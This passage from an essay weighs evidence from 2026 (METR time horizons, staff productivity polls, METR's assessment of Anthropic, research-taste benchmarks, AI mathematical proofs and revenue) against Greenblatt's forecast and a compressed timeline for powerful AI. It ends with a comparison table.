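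On these tasks, where AI can easily catch its own mistakes, the time horizon also seemed to be growing faster than exponentially. The people who had predicted this were therefore partly right, and it happened somewhat earlier than Greenblatt's median guess. But on tasks picked at random inside AI companies, he thought the time horizon was still two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that this gap was not growing quickly.

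Most AI research is not easy to check. The experiments can be very expensive, and someone has to decide which to run and what the results mean. Greenblatt thought AI still had quite bad "taste" and "judgment" in many domains, meaning it often chose poorly when the right choice wasn't obvious. He thought both were improving much more slowly than AI's general ability to work as an agent. This may be because taste comes mostly from pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. He guessed that pretraining improves two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole.

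Greenblatt gave AI a hard research task, improving something that experts had already optimized well. It made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a bit over a week. It was not very good at finding ideas or deciding which to pursue, and spent most of its time on small adjustments. He thought that at the current rate, AI was at least several years from matching the research taste of top experts. But it might not need to, because much of the progress at AI companies comes from fairly uninteresting research, and AI that could engineer very fast would speed that up a lot even with mediocre taste. He also thought pretraining might improve unusually quickly in 2026.

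Greenblatt's median date for "AI R&D parity" was early 2031. Parity is the point at which a leading company would lose less by firing all its AI researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020, a slightly weaker condition than full automation. If parity came before 2035, he expected it to take about 1.75 more years to reach AI that beats top experts at any important research they do remotely.

In an August interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Greenblatt gave a median date of around 2030 or 2031 for full automation of AI research, slightly earlier than his April figures suggest. His median for AI that beats all humans on the job was around 2033. If full automation happened, he would expect the second milestone probably within a year. The medians are further apart than that because each step has some chance of taking a very long time, and these delays add up. He thought AI could already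 match mediocre machine learning researchers, but that such researchers are not very helpful.

The August dates seem to be his latest public forecast, and they predate METR's November report. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, whereas METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. AI Futures Project also cited his private estimate that AI was making research labor 1.7 times as productive, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast by the square-root arithmetic above.

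In another post, listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Greenblatt wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if Anthropic's Mythos model had really made the company's employees four times as productive. If Cotra's conversion is even roughly right, METR's finding implies a gain larger than fourfold.

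## What 2026 has shown so far

AI improved faster in 2026 than Greenblatt had forecast, and by one important measure it kept up with the compressed timeline. But AI's ability to work by itself inside an AI company is much closer to his forecast, and some evidence puts it below.

### Time horizons

On the trend Greenblatt used, METR's time horizon would reach 16 hours at the end of 2026. An Anthropic model reached that level about nine months early. In March, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The time horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, was about 2 hours and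 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5's was about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later with a time horizon of about 12 hours, although Cotra noted that its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

If we halve METR's figure for work inside an AI company, as Greenblatt did, 16 hours becomes one working day. The compressed timeline required exactly that in March, so on this measure Anthropic's prediction was on schedule in the spring. The next step was much harder, because AI had to be succeeding at two-week tasks by June. That means a METR time horizon of 160 hours, a tenfold increase in only three months.

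AI probably missed the milestone of usually succeeding at two-week engineering tasks. In June METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not find the upper limit of its abilities with these tasks. But METR thought the model was a roughly on-trend advance and likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That is a stricter standard than the milestone, so METR's judgment doesn't quite prove a miss. But the description "roughly on-trend" also suggests one, because a tenfold gain in one quarter would have been above trend.

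METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of the November post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, and the original plot showed a doubling every four months. At that rate, 16 hours in March becomes about 76 hours in December, or roughly a working week inside an AI company. This is nearly five times what Greenblatt forecast, but far short of the compressed timeline, in which AI does tasks that take many months by September and no longer needs engineers by December. Even starting from 55 hours, the top of METR's interval, gives only a little over three such weeks.

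Two reanalyses help show how reliable such calculations are. In the first, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long humans take on each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That could put Mythos Preview's horizon at 7 hours or at 37, but the June milestone would still be missed even at the higher figure.

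The other reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), examines what a doubling of the time horizon means. Using 228 tasks and 26 AIs, Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. AI went through most of the easier range in 2023 and 2024. If its time horizon has doubled faster since then, even though doublings have become harder, its underlying ability may have sped up more than the plot suggests.

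### How much faster are the engineers?

In March 2026 Anthropic polled its staff on how much more productive Mythos Preview made them. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean on the order of 4x, according to Anthropic's system card for the model. At face value this is well ahead of even the compressed timeline, in which engineers work 1.8 times as fast in March and almost 3 times as fast in June.

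In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt wrote that AI was very unlikely to be as useful as having everyone work four times as fast. Someone could honestly answer 4x because this week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, even if some were only worth doing because AI makes them quick. Greenblatt guessed that the real speedup was about 1.55x for all technical work and 1.75x for research engineering. Even by this sceptical estimate, AI in April had already reached the engineering speedup he had forecast for December.

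He also calculated how much a real 4x labor speedup would accelerate AI progress. His model is close to the square-root one, but labor has an exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5, and algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress. Four times the labor then makes algorithmic research about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3). Doubling the pace of overall progress would take a labor speedup of about 5.3x. Anthropic had said that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing, which would be 40x if the poll was right. Greenblatt was very sceptical of that.

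If Greenblatt came to believe the 4x figure, his median estimate for AI that automates coding would shorten from four years away to about 1.3 years, and his median for AI R&D parity would shorten from five years to 2.5. The main reason is that he would conclude AI was already more capable than he had realized. Counting from April, parity would still come in late 2028, well after Anthropic's date.

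Earlier self-reports had also been higher than the timeline predicted. Anthropic had published a median of 2x and a mean above 3x for its heaviest users. In a comment quoted by the forum user wunan, the researcher Hjalmar Wijk said that if these numbers were taken literally, progress had been faster than even Greenblatt's post and AI 2027 estimated, but he suspected the numbers were inflated.

METR has also criticized this kind of evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that its staff survey, which predates the 4x poll, provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and cited its own research showing that people's answers to such questions are badly calibrated. But that same month METR (2026) published its own survey, in which it asked separately about gains in speed and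 gains in the value of the work, and called surveys "flawed but useful".

Trials probably understate how much AI speeds up developers. METR (2026) began a new trial of developers' productivity in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that the results were unreliable, mainly because more and more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the measured speedup will be too low. Surveys probably overstate the speedup, so the true figure could be anywhere in a wide range between the survey and trial results.

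### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November METR published an estimate that depends much less on what employees think of their own productivity. The fullest account of its method is Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). From August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

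METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x.

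When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4x. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration isn't real. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. On the other hand, Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic's newer internal models rule out a single jump at Mythos with otherwise steady progress, a reading that the public models alone would allow.

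METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

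Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Readers can therefore examine the 1.9x figure but have to trust METR's judgment on the 80%. METR has often criticized Anthropic, so it is unlikely to be just repeating the company's optimism, but much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation even for those who saw it.

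A doubling of progress implies a labor speedup of roughly 10x under Cotra's conversion. Greenblatt's formula gives 5.3x, partly because it doesn't account for easy discoveries being used up. Cotra, who did not see the unredacted report, also noted that Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a speedup of about 12x from internal models. The closeness of that figure to her 10x is only weak evidence, given the poor record of self-reports.

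Greenblatt's formula gives a smaller number. If AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which is the AI Futures Project's reading of METR's estimate, the formula implies a labor speedup of about 3.7x. He considered exponents on labor from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and these would give speedups from 11x down to 2.8x. His central case is therefore close to the 4x he had said would radically shorten his timelines.

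The AI Futures Project did shorten its timelines. The size of the speedup shocked even forecasters who had expected fast progress. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November. Lifland and colleagues now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, which is closer to powerful AI, will arrive before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027, the same month AI research becomes fully automated in the compressed timeline. The median is later if they also assume a speedup of only 1.2x in May.

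They also calculated that the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. This is the best evidence for Anthropic's prediction. The compressed timeline starts four months behind that scenario in October 2025 and has to finish six months ahead of it in March 2027. At an even rate, it would be a bit less than four months ahead in November 2026, so a five-month lead puts Anthropic's prediction on schedule by pace alone.

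But a fast pace doesn't show how close AI is to the level that counts as powerful. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers saw "signs of life". In the compressed timeline, a company no longer needs research engineers a month or two later.

### Work that is hard to check

OpenAI has published the figures closest to what Greenblatt wanted to measure, because they concern an AI company's own work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This suggests a 50% time horizon of about three hours, less than half the working day Greenblatt forecast for December. The comparison isn't exact,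 because researchers choose which tasks to hand over, while Greenblatt had in mind engineering tasks picked at random.

Success also varied widely by task. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users. In the compressed timeline, AI writes production-ready software of that kind for an unfamiliar chip by June.

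Models do worst on tasks that require deciding what is worth doing. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In METR's June tests, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task. METR tested Mythos 5's successor in September and published the results in November (METR, 2026). The newer model did substantially better on verifiable tasks, but METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

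Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested research judgment directly in *TASTE*, where a model chooses the better of two AI safety proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Models had improved enormously at other tasks in the meantime, so general progress doesn't seem to improve research judgment automatically.

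Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They accept that AI is improving quickly and may eventually automate AI research, but they expect people and organizations to determine how quickly its effects are felt. The evidence supports their claim of a chasm. It is less clear how much the chasm supports Greenblatt's forecast, because fast engineering may make up for poor taste, and METR's assessment suggests that this is already happening to some extent.

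### Nobel-level work

Anthropic's definition requires AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, and in mathematics AI arguably does. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis. In December Anthropic published Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem, which had also been open for decades. Amodei's essay gave proving unsolved theorems as an example of what powerful AI would do, and this part of the definition now looks satisfied. Clark's doubt in May that AI could produce unorthodox ideas also looks weaker.

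Mathematics is unusually favorable to AI, though, because a computer can check a proof. A biologist has to wait for an experiment, and may not learn for years whether the result is important. AI could be better at mathematics than any person and still be unable to tell which experiment a laboratory should run next.

AI is further behind on office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Two of the six have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the kind of measure METR's public estimate depends on. One small research organization doesn't represent the whole economy, but if the best models can't yet meet its standard, AI would have to improve very quickly to be able to take over most remote white-collar jobs by July 2027.

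### Revenue, and the comparison

Greenblatt's forecast of about $100 billion in annualized AI company revenue by May 2027 looks too low. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and was growing at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. At the 2025 rate, $13 billion in annualized revenue at the start of 2026 would grow to $100 billion by May 2027, and OpenAI alone already had more than $13 billion. This is weak evidence about Anthropic's prediction, because Greenblatt expected revenue to grow very quickly without powerful AI.

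The table compares the main measures. An asterisk marks an observation of something other than what the forecasts describe, such as employees' own estimates or tasks that researchers chose to hand to AI.

| Measure | Compressed timeline | Greenblatt's forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon, March 2026 | 16 hours | About 6 hours, and 16 by December | 16 hours or more |
| Task length inside an AI company | Many months (September) | Nearly a day (December) | 46% success at 2 to 4 hours (OpenAI, October)* |
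| Engineering speedup | About 5x (September) | 1.75x (December) | 4x (March poll); about 12x (autumn self-reports)* |
| Pace of AI progress | Nearly 4 months ahead of AI 2027 (November) | 1.15x to 1.3x during 2026 | About 2x on well-specified tasks, 1.7x from AI alone; 5 months ahead of AI 2027* |
| Annualized revenue | None given | About $100 billion (May 2027) | Growing 8x a year in early 2026* |
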